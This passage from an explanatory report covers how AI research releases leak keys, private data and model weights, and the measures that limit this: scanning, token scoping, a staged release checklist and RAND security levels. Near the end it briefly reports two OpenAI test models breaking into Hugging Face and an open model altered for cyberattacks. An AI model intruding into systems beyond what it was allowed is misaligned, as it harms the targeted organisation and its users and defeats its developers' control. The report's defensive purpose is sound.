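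Scanners can miss even familiar keys because of the file format. Many datasets use *Parquet*, a table format that usually compresses its contents, so a scanner that doesn't decompress the file reads only compressed bytes. Some scanners also skip whole file types to reduce false alarms. Basak and colleagues found that GitGuardian's ggshield ignored HTML files, although these were among the five file types with the most secrets in SecretBench.

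A container image consists of layers, each of which records the changes since the previous one. If a developer adds a key in one layer and deletes it in the next, the key no longer appears in the running container, but anyone who downloads the image can still read it in the earlier layer. A scanner has to unpack every layer to find it.

A scanner that reads an entire notebook can find a key printed in the output, but one that extracts only the code will miss it. Scanning ordinary source code can't reveal what the program will print when it runs. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) makes this point about skills, which are packages of instructions and code for AI agents, and adds that existing detectors also miss credentials in written instructions.

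Some links grant access without looking like keys. GitHub's *Secret protection expands default pattern support* (2025) lists Azure's signed links among its secret types, but a link to a Google document looks the same whether anyone can open it or only its owner can. To tell which, a scanner would have to open the link without logging in.

Secret scanners offer even less protection for private text and weights. A confidential message has no special format, and a checkpoint that a team wants to keep secret looks like one it plans to release. A clean scan is therefore almost no evidence that a release is free of private data or contains the right model.

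### What Hugging Face does

Hugging Face scans uploads with TruffleHog and emails users about live secrets. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, users can turn these emails off, and secrets that the scanner couldn't verify may still work. A researcher who receives no email may therefore still have working secrets in her files.

Hugging Face automatically revokes exposed tokens only for Enterprise customers, but anyone who has a leaked token can disable it without logging in, through a service described in Hugging Face's *User access tokens*. Hugging Face then emails the owner. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so thieves can't use it to find out whether a stolen token is valid.

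Letting strangers revoke tokens adds little risk, because they must have a token to revoke it and could already misuse it. The service accepts many tokens at once, so a company that scans datasets could disable every Hugging Face token it found without tracing the owners. Few of the other providers whose keys appear in datasets are known to offer anything similar.

According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, an organization's administrator can block a member's token from the organization's files, but the token still works everywhere else.

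### Warning, blocking and revocation

In February 2024, GitHub began blocking uploads to public repositories by default if they contained a secret it recognized, according to its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). The user can remove the secret or override the block. GitHub's *About push protection* says that an override produces no alert unless push protection is also enabled for the repository itself, which is off by default. A researcher can therefore publish a key without alerting the rest of the team.

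Other companies revoke exposed keys automatically. GitLab revokes its own personal access tokens for customers on its most expensive plan, according to its *Automatic response to leaked secrets*. HubSpot, a marketing software company, introduced automatic revocation in 2024 for tokens found on public GitHub, as its *Public Beta* announced.

| | When it takes effect | What the user still has to do | Main weakness |
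|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | After publication | Read the warning, revoke the key and replace it in any programs that use it | The key works until somebody acts |
| Blocking | Before publication | Remove the key from the files and their unpublished history | The user can override it, and it covers only recognized formats |
| Automatic revocation | After publication | Create a new key and put it in any programs that use it | Programs may stop working, and thieves may have used the key first |

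These responses differ in how many false alarms are acceptable. An unnecessary email wastes a minute, but an unnecessary block interrupts somebody's work, and developers who get many of them will learn to override them without checking. GitHub therefore has good reason to block only formats it can recognize confidently, even though this lets other secrets through. False alarms are hardly a problem for automatic revocation, because the company that issued a key can check it against its own records.

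For a researcher's own key, blocking is the best of the three because the key never becomes public. Blocking would help less with strangers' keys in a scraped dataset, which would still work and remain public where the crawler found them.

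## A release procedure that limits exposure

A scanner can find a forgotten key, but the team has to decide which files to publish and make sure nothing else goes out with them. Suppose a research group is about to release a paper with its training code, a labelled dataset and the last of forty checkpoints. So far, everything has been in a private Git repository and a shared storage bucket. The steps below draw on the causes of known leaks and advice from software companies and public bodies. No known experiment has tested the whole procedure.

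### Listing the files to publish

The group starts by listing every file it plans to publish, along with each file's size and hash. It can later use the hash to confirm that it published the fortieth checkpoint and not one it meant to keep private. The list should also name the dataset's columns, because a table of labelled sentences may include the labellers' email addresses.

Many teams publish a whole folder except for the files on an exclusion list. If the training script starts writing a log that contains a key, they will publish it unless somebody remembers to exclude it. A list of files approved for release keeps new files like this log private until somebody adds them. The developers of Puppeteer, a tool for controlling web browsers, switched to an approved list for this reason.

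Developers can list the files to publish in an npm package's settings. If the list contains only index.js, npm packs that file, the readme and the settings file, and leaves out everything else in the folder, according to npm's *Publishing what you mean to publish*. InfoQ mentions such a list as one way to have kept the source map out of Claude Code, but this would have worked only if the list had left out the map's folder. Developers often keep source maps in the same folder as the finished program, as in the example package in Flavio Copes' *Package foundations*, so listing the whole folder would publish the map too.

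The team has to update the list of approved files whenever it adds a file, which is a nuisance in a fast-changing project but little work for a single release. A key inside an approved file would still be released. Pennekamp and colleagues found that removing unused files from arXiv submissions would have eliminated 33% of the GPS locations and 20% of the links, but only 5.9% of the comments that were unique to a paper.

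### Exporting the files without their history

The group now copies the listed files into an empty directory and builds the release there. Truffle Security's *Securely open sourcing on GitHub* recommends backing up the project, deleting Git's history folder, and starting a new repository. Readers then get a single commit, without the earlier ones and any keys in them. However, its commands add everything left in the project folder except files Git has been told to ignore. Starting from an empty directory avoids publishing stray files this way.

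A new repository also has no old workflow logs, which are records of past automatic jobs. If the group made its existing GitHub repository public instead, everyone could read its old logs, according to GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*. The change would also disable the repository's *push rulesets*, which can block uploads of certain file types.

The main drawback of publishing only a snapshot of the code is losing its history. *Making source code open and reusable*, a British government guide, recommends keeping the history because it documents the work. But a Ministry of Justice team that ran a booking service for prison visits published its existing code as a single snapshot, then continued working in public. *How to open up closed code* (2018) reports that the team didn't have to change its passwords, but other developers lost useful context.

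Readers of a paper mostly want the version of the code that produced the results, so the group can keep the commit history in its private repository. The group should still revoke any keys it knows are in that repository, in case a colleague makes it public later.

The group then runs the code from the new directory, preferably on a computer that nobody has set up for the project. This reveals files missing from the list and scripts that depend on a key or folder on somebody's machine. Fixing these problems may take longer than any other step, but otherwise readers would have the same problems.

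### Cleaning notebooks, data and the paper's source

Common notebook programs can clear a notebook's output with one command. This removes any keys printed there but leaves any typed into the code.

Clearing a notebook's output also removes the charts and tables. If readers need these, the group can delete any lines that print settings, clear the output, run the notebook again from the top and publish the result. If the notebook needs a key for an outside service, the group can use a temporary one and revoke it before publishing, so that the key no longer works even if the notebook printed it.

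The group should scan the dataset for secrets, particularly if it contains conversations or scraped pages. It can clean the paper's LaTeX source with ALC-NG and then compare the new PDF with the old one. Dubniczky and colleagues also advise authors never to keep passwords, private links or notes to themselves in the project folder, which leaves less to clean.

Ten of the 112 authors who completed Pennekamp and colleagues' survey said they had cleaned their sources before submitting. Cleaning seemed to reduce the number of unique comments by 36%, but all of their papers still had problems. The survey went only to authors with apparent leaks, so it probably left out those who had cleaned their sources successfully.

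### Using separate storage and private defaults

The checkpoint is too large for an ordinary Git repository, so the group creates a new model page or storage account and copies only the approved files there, as Wiz recommended after the Microsoft exposure. The other thirty-nine checkpoints stay where they are, so an overly broad download link cannot expose them.

Storing the extra copy of a 62-gigabyte checkpoint would cost about $1.24 a month at two cents per gigabyte, roughly what large cloud providers have charged.

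New repositories should stay private until somebody has reviewed them. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, organizations on its paid plans can make new repositories private by default, or let only administrators make them public. Hugging Face presents these settings as a way to stop members from accidentally publishing confidential files. Changing the default doesn't affect existing repositories, so the group would have to check those itself.

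GitHub also charges for the strictest control, which limits an organization's members to creating private repositories. It requires the Enterprise Cloud plan, according to GitHub's *Restricting repository creation in your organization*. A small group can select "private" for each new repository for free, but somebody will eventually forget.

A private default would have kept Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos off the public web. Its main drawback is that collaborators will sometimes have to ask for access.

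### Limiting the upload token

Besides fine-grained tokens, Hugging Face still offers two broader types. A *read* token can download everything its owner can, including private models, and a *write* token can also change everything its owner can. For this release, the group needs a fine-grained token that can write to the new repository and do nothing else.

Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, so that the owner can cancel one without interrupting other work. The group should delete the upload token after the upload. Some dataset publishers in Ayrey's scan had leaked the token they used for uploading. If that token had been able to change only one public repository, a thief could have tampered with the dataset but not reached the publisher's private models.

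By default, an organization on Hugging Face accepts all three types of access token. Administrators on paid plans can choose to accept only fine-grained tokens, or to approve each one first. The first setting blocks the broad older types, but a member can still create a fine-grained token with access to many of the organization's repositories. The second setting lets an administrator reject such a token. However, Hugging Face automatically approves administrators' own tokens, which can do the most damage if they leak.

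GitHub also has fine-grained tokens, but according to its *Managing your personal access tokens*, researchers can't use them for a repository on which they are outside collaborators. Some members of a joint project between universities may therefore need an older type of token with broader access.

### Publishing without a stored key

Projects that publish often usually automate their uploads with a service such as GitHub Actions. This used to require storing a Hugging Face token in the service, where it could leak through a log. In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced an alternative in which the service proves its identity for each upload and receives a temporary token (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026).

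Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes the exchange:

1. The owner of a model page records which GitHub repository may publish to it, and preferably which branch and workflow file. None of this information has to be secret.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues an identity token, a signed statement of the repository, branch and workflow that it comes from.
3. The workflow sends this statement to Hugging Face and names the page it wants to change.
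4. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the statement with the owner's record. Every recorded detail must match exactly.
5. Hugging Face returns an upload token that works only for that page and expires after 60 minutes.

A stranger who knows the names of the repository, branch and workflow can't upload anything, because only GitHub can sign the statement. An upload token stolen while the workflow is running works for at most an hour. PyPI has offered this method since 2023, and its upload tokens last 15 minutes.

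People who can change the workflow can still misuse it. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that, by default, this includes anyone who can commit to the repository without approval. PyPI suggests requiring a named reviewer to approve each run. It also recommends building the package in a separate job, so that the build software never has access to the upload token. These measures don't check the package's contents, so an automated upload can publish a private file as easily as a manual one.

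Setting up the exchange is easy for ordinary packages. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) says that an official tool handles nearly all of it for 99% of PyPI publishers. It is harder for a checkpoint on a university's computing cluster, which GitHub's machines may not be able to reach. Hugging Face accepts other identity services that follow the same standard, OpenID Connect, but someone at the university would have to configure one. The 60-minute limit is less of a problem, since a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer 450 gigabytes in that time. For a single release, it is simpler to use a fine-grained token and delete it the same day.

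By late 2025, about 45,000 PyPI projects had set up this method. Its share of uploaded files rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). Developers evidently find it practical, but these figures don't measure its effect on token leaks.

### Reviewing the release as an outsider

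A colleague who did not prepare the release now downloads it with an account that can reach the new repositories but none of the group's other files. She compares the files and their hashes with the list, looks for hidden files, and confirms that the Git history contains only one commit. She also runs a secret scanner and opens each notebook as plain text, in case a key is somewhere the notebook program doesn't display.

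She then tries each download link without logging in and checks whether it also gives access to other files in the same storage. This takes a few minutes and would probably have revealed that Microsoft's link gave access to the whole storage account.

Software packages need a similar test. Flavio Copes installs each finished package in an empty directory before publishing it, and recommends an automatic check that stops the release if the package contains an unexpected file. He also compares the package's size with the previous version's. Either the file check or the size comparison would probably have caught Claude Code's large source map.

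npm now lets a team require human approval before an automated release becomes public. An automatic job uploads the package to a waiting area, and a maintainer has to log in with a second proof of identity and approve it. The job can't approve its own upload. For publishing connections set up since 3 September 2026, this is the default, and the owner has to choose to allow direct publishing, according to npm's *Trusted publishers*. It will only prevent leaks if the maintainer looks at the files before approving them.

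Google asks its staff to put code in an internal repository for review before releasing it. *Preparing For Release* tells them to read all the comments and remove code names, internal file paths and server addresses. It also warns them not to rely on Google's open-source office, which mainly checks licences and legal issues. A central reviewer may not know which model names are still secret, so someone from the project should review the release too.

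### Checking again after publication

Once the repositories are public, the reviewer should immediately repeat the test without logging in, because the change can expose logs or other material that she could not see before. She should also download the paper's source from arXiv and compare it with the cleaned copy. If she finds a key, the group has to revoke it.

The group should repeat the check whenever someone replaces a link or changes a setting. A check on the day someone extended the expiry date of Microsoft's link to 2051 could have ended that exposure twenty months earlier.

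Before publishing, the group should also add a contact address to the repository's front page, so that people who find a leak can report it without the trouble Wiz had reaching AI companies. A shared mailbox is better than a doctoral student's university address, which may stop working when she graduates.

The contact address is useful only if somebody who reads the messages can act on them. The group needs a revocation plan that lists each key the project uses, who can revoke it, and which programs will need the replacement. NHSBSA's *Rewriting Git history*, guidance from a British health-service agency, also tells developers to update their programs with the new value. For data and weights, the plan should list who can shut off access to the storage and where to find the download records. The group should turn on detailed logging before the release.

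### Which controls would have helped in past cases

The table's entries are inferred from the known causes of each incident and assume that the team applied each control properly. "Prevented" means the control would have kept outsiders from reaching the private material or obtaining a working key, and "shortened" means it would have ended the exposure sooner.

| Incident | Approved and cleaned files | Separate storage or private default | Narrow or short-lived access | Outsider review | Contact and revocation plan |
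|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link | Not affected | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Not affected |
| Anthropic's draft announcement | Not affected | Prevented | Not affected | Shortened | Not affected |
| Claude Code's source map | Prevented | Not affected | Not affected | Prevented | Not affected |
| Hugging Face token in a deleted fork | Not affected | Not affected | Prevented for most of the 1,000 models | Not affected | Shortened |
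| Publishers' own tokens in their datasets | Prevented | Not affected | Shortened | Prevented | Shortened |
| Infura key in WildChat | Prevented | Not affected | Not affected | Prevented | Shortened |
| Keys copied from public web pages into datasets | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Shortened |
| Private document links in arXiv sources | Prevented | Not affected | Prevented | Prevented | Shortened |
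| LLaMA's weights | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |

Review by an outsider would have helped in six of the nine cases, more than any other preventive control. That count may be too high, because it is easy to say afterwards what a reviewer should have noticed. A reviewer with hundreds of files to check could also wrongly dismiss a real leak, as Microsoft did with its storage link. This is another reason to keep the approved list short.

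Filtering a dataset can't protect keys that are already on public web pages, and no check on the files can stop an approved applicant from sharing the model weights with others, as probably happened with LLaMA.

Little direct evidence shows how much these practices reduce leaks. None of the available studies compares similar groups with and without approved lists, private defaults or second-person reviews. The case for these controls is based on known incidents and on how the systems work. The case for short-lived tokens is stronger because an expired token cannot be used, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevent in research groups.

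Offering a cleaning tool is evidently not enough to prevent exposure. Pennekamp and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in hidden material after LaTeX cleaning tools appeared or after arXiv recommended them. In their survey, 28% of authors had heard of such tools, but only 11% regularly used one.

### Costs for small groups and large laboratories

The procedure might take a small academic group about a day the first time, mostly to make the code run from a clean directory. Later releases should be faster because the group can reuse its list and scripts. Most steps need no paid software. The group would have to pay to enforce private repositories or restrict its members' tokens, but a group of five can probably manage with a written rule and an occasional check.

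Finding a reviewer may be harder, because the only other person who understands the code may be a co-author with the same deadline. A colleague from another project could still compare the files with the list and test the links, since neither task requires knowledge of the research.

A large laboratory can afford paid controls and specialist reviewers, but it also has more people who can make a mistake and more unreleased material to protect. Google's *Getting Approval* describes a process in which every release needs a formal record and approval from the author's manager and other reviewers. Models and datasets also go through a review under the company's AI principles. This takes far more staff time than a small group's check, but a laboratory with valuable private weights has good reason to spend it.

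Such a process might lead researchers to publish less. A day's work is little compared with the months a paper takes, but waiting for approval could make a group miss a conference deadline or decide not to release its code. The available sources don't measure how often this happens. Google tries to limit the problem by telling managers to approve releases unless there is a good reason not to. It also has a faster route for some sample code and tells staff to ask for help if approval takes more than three business days.

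A team can also reduce delay by working in public from the start, as *Making source code open and reusable* recommends. It then has to plan early how to keep sensitive information out, and has no private history to clean up at the end. But a key committed by mistake is public immediately, so this approach suits code better than unreleased checkpoints or personal data.

*AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, another British government guide, tells teams never to commit secrets, even to private repositories, and to treat closed code as an exception they must justify. A research group could apply the same approach to its checks. A short script with no private data might need only a file list, a scan and a quick review by a colleague, while a checkpoint stored beside unreleased models would need the full procedure.

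## Open research and the protection of frontier model weights

Most research groups intend to share nearly everything they release. A company with a frontier model also has files it wants to keep private, and it often employs researchers who expect to publish. These researchers have to follow the norms of open research while keeping those files secret.

### What conferences ask authors to share

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells them to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. This can include code, data, model weights, or a description of the code or computing power used.

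NeurIPS "strongly encourages" authors to submit their code if a main contribution depends on an experiment. Ideally, other people should be able to run the code as submitted. If they can't, the authors must explain why. The conference gives software that isn't free and special hardware as examples of possible reasons. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it doesn't include a company's wish to keep its model secret.

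The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, rewards sharing with badges on published papers. One badge is for artifacts that anyone can get from a permanent archive. Others are for artifacts that reviewers have tested and for results that another team has reproduced.

Sharing lets outsiders check the work and look for problems its authors never considered. Ayrey's team could count the live keys in Ai2's training data only because Ai2 publishes that data. Sharing weights also helps people who can't afford to train a large model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024).

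These rules don't oblige a company to publish frontier weights. NeurIPS says authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. A company can also submit a paper without releasing any weights. Much of the pressure to share therefore probably comes from colleagues' expectations.

NeurIPS encourages authors to put new datasets in a repository that will preserve them long term, under a permanent identifier. This helps later researchers find the data behind a paper, but it can also make an accidental exposure harder to undo, because the repository preserves any private material in the data.

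### RAND's five security levels

The security levels that AI companies and governments now refer to come from RAND's report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies, and defined five levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attackers' budget for one operation | Main measures added for weights |
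|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Basic security practices |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 | All copies in a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million | Fewer people with access, and software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits outgoing data |
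| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely separate network, except for models in public use |

RAND designed the security levels to prevent theft, but some of the measures would also prevent accidental exposure. A developer that keeps every copy of its weights in a few monitored systems is unlikely to leave one in the storage account it uses for public downloads. RAND warns that thieves can still get the weights from a less secure copy, however well the developer protects the others.

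Limiting outgoing data works because weights are so large:

transfer time = file size / permitted rate

If a developer lets only one megabit per second out of its storage, copying a one-terabyte model, which is eight trillion bits, would take about 93 days. Copying a 14-gigabyte model would take only 31 hours, and a 40-character access key less than a thousandth of a second. So the limit protects large models much better than small ones, and it does not protect secrets or written plans.

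RAND's experts disagreed about the two measures that would affect researchers most. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the developer cut access to perhaps a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal work, but others expected them to be ineffective and to severely harm legitimate use.

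### Requirements in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also comply with the Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

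A developer that signs the code has to keep a register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights. It should receive an alert if anyone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage. It must also approve each person and program with access and review these permissions at least every six months. Finally, it has to make the weights harder to extract, for instance by limiting outgoing data. A developer can replace these measures with others that achieve the same purpose.

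The code covers "unauthorised releases" as well as theft, so it presumably applies to accidents. The register and alerts could help a developer notice weights in the wrong place before a public link exposed them. But the listed measures do not include a review of what staff publish, so a developer could adopt all of them and still leave researchers to check their own releases.

These duties end once the developer publishes the weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense, because a thief could download the better model instead. This exemption means the code will cover fewer closed models as open-weight models improve.

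The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. It covers the security of AI systems in general, and the government intended it as the basis for an international standard.

Companies have also set rules for themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic described its protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Access to the weights required a second person's approval and expired automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit outgoing data, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security. It did not design these protections to stop states that targeted the company specifically, or insiders who could already get access to systems that process weights. Most accidents should be easier to stop than such attackers, because an employee who makes a mistake isn't trying to get around the controls.

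Anthropic has since become more cautious about what it promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Security at roughly RAND's SL4 is now among the recommendations, for models that could automate AI research or replace scarce weapons experts. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning: a developer that adopts such measures alone could fall behind its competitors and make the world less safe.

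Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation, the *Advanced AI Framework*, also leaves the status of accidents unclear (Anthropic, 2026). It counts "unauthorized exfiltration" of weights as a critical safety incident. Exfiltration usually means taking data out of a system without permission, so the term may not cover weights that the developer published by mistake.

Few companies say publicly which of RAND's levels they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, but added that this was not public information.

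### Where sharing and secrecy conflict in daily work

At a company that publishes some of its research, the same person may work on both a public dataset and an unreleased model. If she uses one access token for both, a mistake in the public project can expose the unreleased model. Separate tokens would prevent much of the damage, but researchers would then have to manage more logins and move files between systems.

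AI tools can also carry information between projects that a company wants to keep separate. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show employees information they aren't allowed to see. An employee could then put it in a public project without realizing it was secret.

Employees' personal accounts, where Wiz found many of the leaked company secrets, are harder to control. Conference rules may add to the problem. NeurIPS hides authors' identities from reviewers, so authors have to remove identifying information from their code and links. An author might upload the code from a new account with no visible connection to her employer. The company's security staff would have trouble finding the account, and their scanners and private-by-default settings would not cover it.

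Deadlines give researchers a reason to skip checks. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) includes a policy of prioritizing leak prevention over other goals, but a conference won't move its deadline because a security review is late. Microsoft's WizardLM-2 team published its model before running a required test, although nobody has said a deadline was to blame.

Some experiments also need more than a model's answers. Researchers who study how a model works often record its *activations*, the numbers it calculates inside each layer as it processes text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and they record 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each:

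100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 megabytes per token

A page of about 1,000 tokens would produce two gigabytes of data, which would take almost four and a half hours to move out of the protected system at one megabit per second. Training experiments can produce even more, because they calculate a *gradient*, which contains a number for each weight showing how to adjust it. A limit strict enough to stop someone from copying the weights would therefore block these experiments too, unless the researchers analyzed the data inside the protected system and took out only the results.

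### The case for keeping frontier weights closed

People who want frontier weights to stay closed argue that releasing them is itself dangerous, because nobody can undo a release. Anthropic noted in its May 2025 report that its misuse tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it released the weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. RAND adds that once a model's weights are public, protecting the remaining copies has no value.

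This is a strong argument for testing a model before deciding to release it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and it gets stronger as models become more capable. But it concerns deliberate releases, and the known accidents give much weaker support to the idea that a culture of sharing is to blame for leaks.

Microsoft's exposure began with a research release, but other leaks did not. Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed, exposed a draft announcement through its website and source code through a commercial product. An employee of an early customer leaked the miqu model. A company that stopped publishing research would avoid only some of these risks, because it would still have a website, software packages and customers.

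Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't prevent all harm from it. The two models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. But because they ran on OpenAI's own systems, the company could at least shut them down and examine what they had done.

### The case for open-weight models

Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the same intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent records of the attack to leading commercial models. The records contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they had no way to distinguish investigators from attackers.

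The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Staff used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days this would normally take. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the records from going to another company.

*American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying "we defended ourselves with an open model". He also argued that American companies are falling behind because they work "in silos", while Chinese developers build on each other's research. Stan points out that this view suits a company whose business is hosting open models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the site over the previous year, but download share doesn't show whether sharing made the models better.

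The investigation is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that they control. It is weaker evidence that developers should release their best models, since GLM-5.2 was good enough. A developer of closed models could also give approved investigators a version with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its filters. But investigators would have to arrange this access before an attack, and would usually still have to send their records to the developer. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

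Attackers can also run an open-weight model without restrictions, and someone had altered GLM-5.3 and advertised it for cyberattacks. Neither case shows whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. The Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. Depending on its terms, a ban could have left the company without the model it used.

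Supporters of openness also say that secrecy makes a developer's mistakes harder to find. This is true of private training data, but outsiders can do some of the same checking on a model whose weights aren't public if the developer lets them test it on the developer's own systems.

### The case that accidents are just poor practice

Others say that most accidents result from bad habits and are not evidence about whether research should be open. This explanation fits the known cases best. Microsoft could have published the same models from a separate storage account, and Anthropic could have kept its drafts private by default, without either company publishing less.

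Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists in AI and security how easily different attackers could steal a company's research methods. The specialists thought even amateurs could take advantage of exposed passwords and wrong settings, because these are the company's mistakes and take little skill to exploit.

But calling accidents poor practice doesn't make them easy to eliminate. Microsoft and Anthropic both have security teams. Suppose that only one release in 10,000 accidentally exposes weights, and that a large company makes 500 releases a year. The chance of at least one such accident in a year would be:

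1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 4.9%

These numbers are illustrative, but a risk of this size might be acceptable for passwords, which the company can revoke, and unacceptable for the weights of a dangerous model. Better checks would lower the risk of each release. If the systems used for publishing had no access to the weights, the company could publish as often as it liked with very little risk of exposing them.

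### Separating research from stored weights

The most ambitious plan for such a separation comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its work, though not all contributors necessarily endorse the result. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research network with no connection to the internet, where the weights of the most sensitive models would stay in even more isolated areas called *weight enclaves*.

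Training, fine-tuning and research that needs direct access to weights would take place inside an enclave, where only tested and signed code could run. Other research would take place outside it. Hardware would limit how much data could leave, so that the weights would be safe even if other protections failed. For larger transfers, staff would have to carry encrypted disks.

The main drawback is that work becomes slower and less flexible. Each enclave has to be in a single building, but some developers may want to train a model across several sites, which would need to exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits might prevent this. They are unsure whether anyone can protect a long-distance connection well enough to relax the limits.

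Anthropic has tested part of this approach. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) said in May that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and run some of its normal work in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It did not publish a figure for the loss. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

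Most developers could start with the much simpler step of keeping public releases in separate storage. Researchers could no longer publish directly from the folders where they work, but they would not have to move their experiments to a new network.

### Gated and staged release

A gated release lets approved researchers run any experiment they like, including ones the developer would not have thought of. But the developer has to trust everyone it approves, and someone approved for access to LLaMA probably leaked its weights. Approval can also exclude people without a well-known employer or university, who may be least able to get access another way.

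A *staged* release begins with limited access and expands if nothing goes wrong. The European code gives the example of letting approved users send requests to a model while its weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can watch how people use the model and withdraw access if it finds a problem. Until the developer releases the weights, readers of the paper can't fully check its results, and other researchers can't build on the model freely. If the developer never releases them, the model stays closed, and only approved users can access it.

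### Outside research on the developer's systems

A developer can also let outside researchers study a model in depth without giving them a copy. Under the European code, independent evaluators should get enough access to test the model properly. This can include access to its activations and gradients, and to a version with few or no safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. It also bars the developer from storing or analyzing the evaluators' tests without permission.

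This allows much more scrutiny than a public chatbot does, but the developer still provides the computers and usually chooses the evaluators. Anthropic has promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them deeper access than outside testers normally get. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who should pay evaluators and how to protect their independence.

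Hosted access is also less useful for long-term research. If the developer changes or retires the model, others may be unable to repeat an experiment, whereas they could keep using downloaded weights for years. Every outsider with deep access also adds a possible route to the model, as a vendor's systems reportedly did for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Publishing methods without weights

The compromise that fits conference rules most easily is to describe how a model works and keep its weights secret. Readers can learn from the method and try it on smaller models, but they can't check the original results directly, and few can afford to train a comparable model. Even a team with enough money might get somewhat different results because the paper left out a detail.

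The method may also be more valuable to a competitor than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That amounts to an improvement of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times per year

A new method that halves the computing power needed equals about eight months of average progress. Someone with stolen weights can use one model immediately, while a competitor with a new training method can apply it to every later model if it has the computers and staff.

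Methods are also much harder to keep secret than weights. A limit on outgoing data would delay the theft of a large model for months, but it would not stop a researcher from explaining an idea at a conference. The higher security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would interfere with open research far more than securing the weights would.

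Many methods make models both safer and more capable, so it is hard for a developer to publish safety methods while holding back those that increase capability. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers, made language models better at doing what their developers intended and also much more useful.
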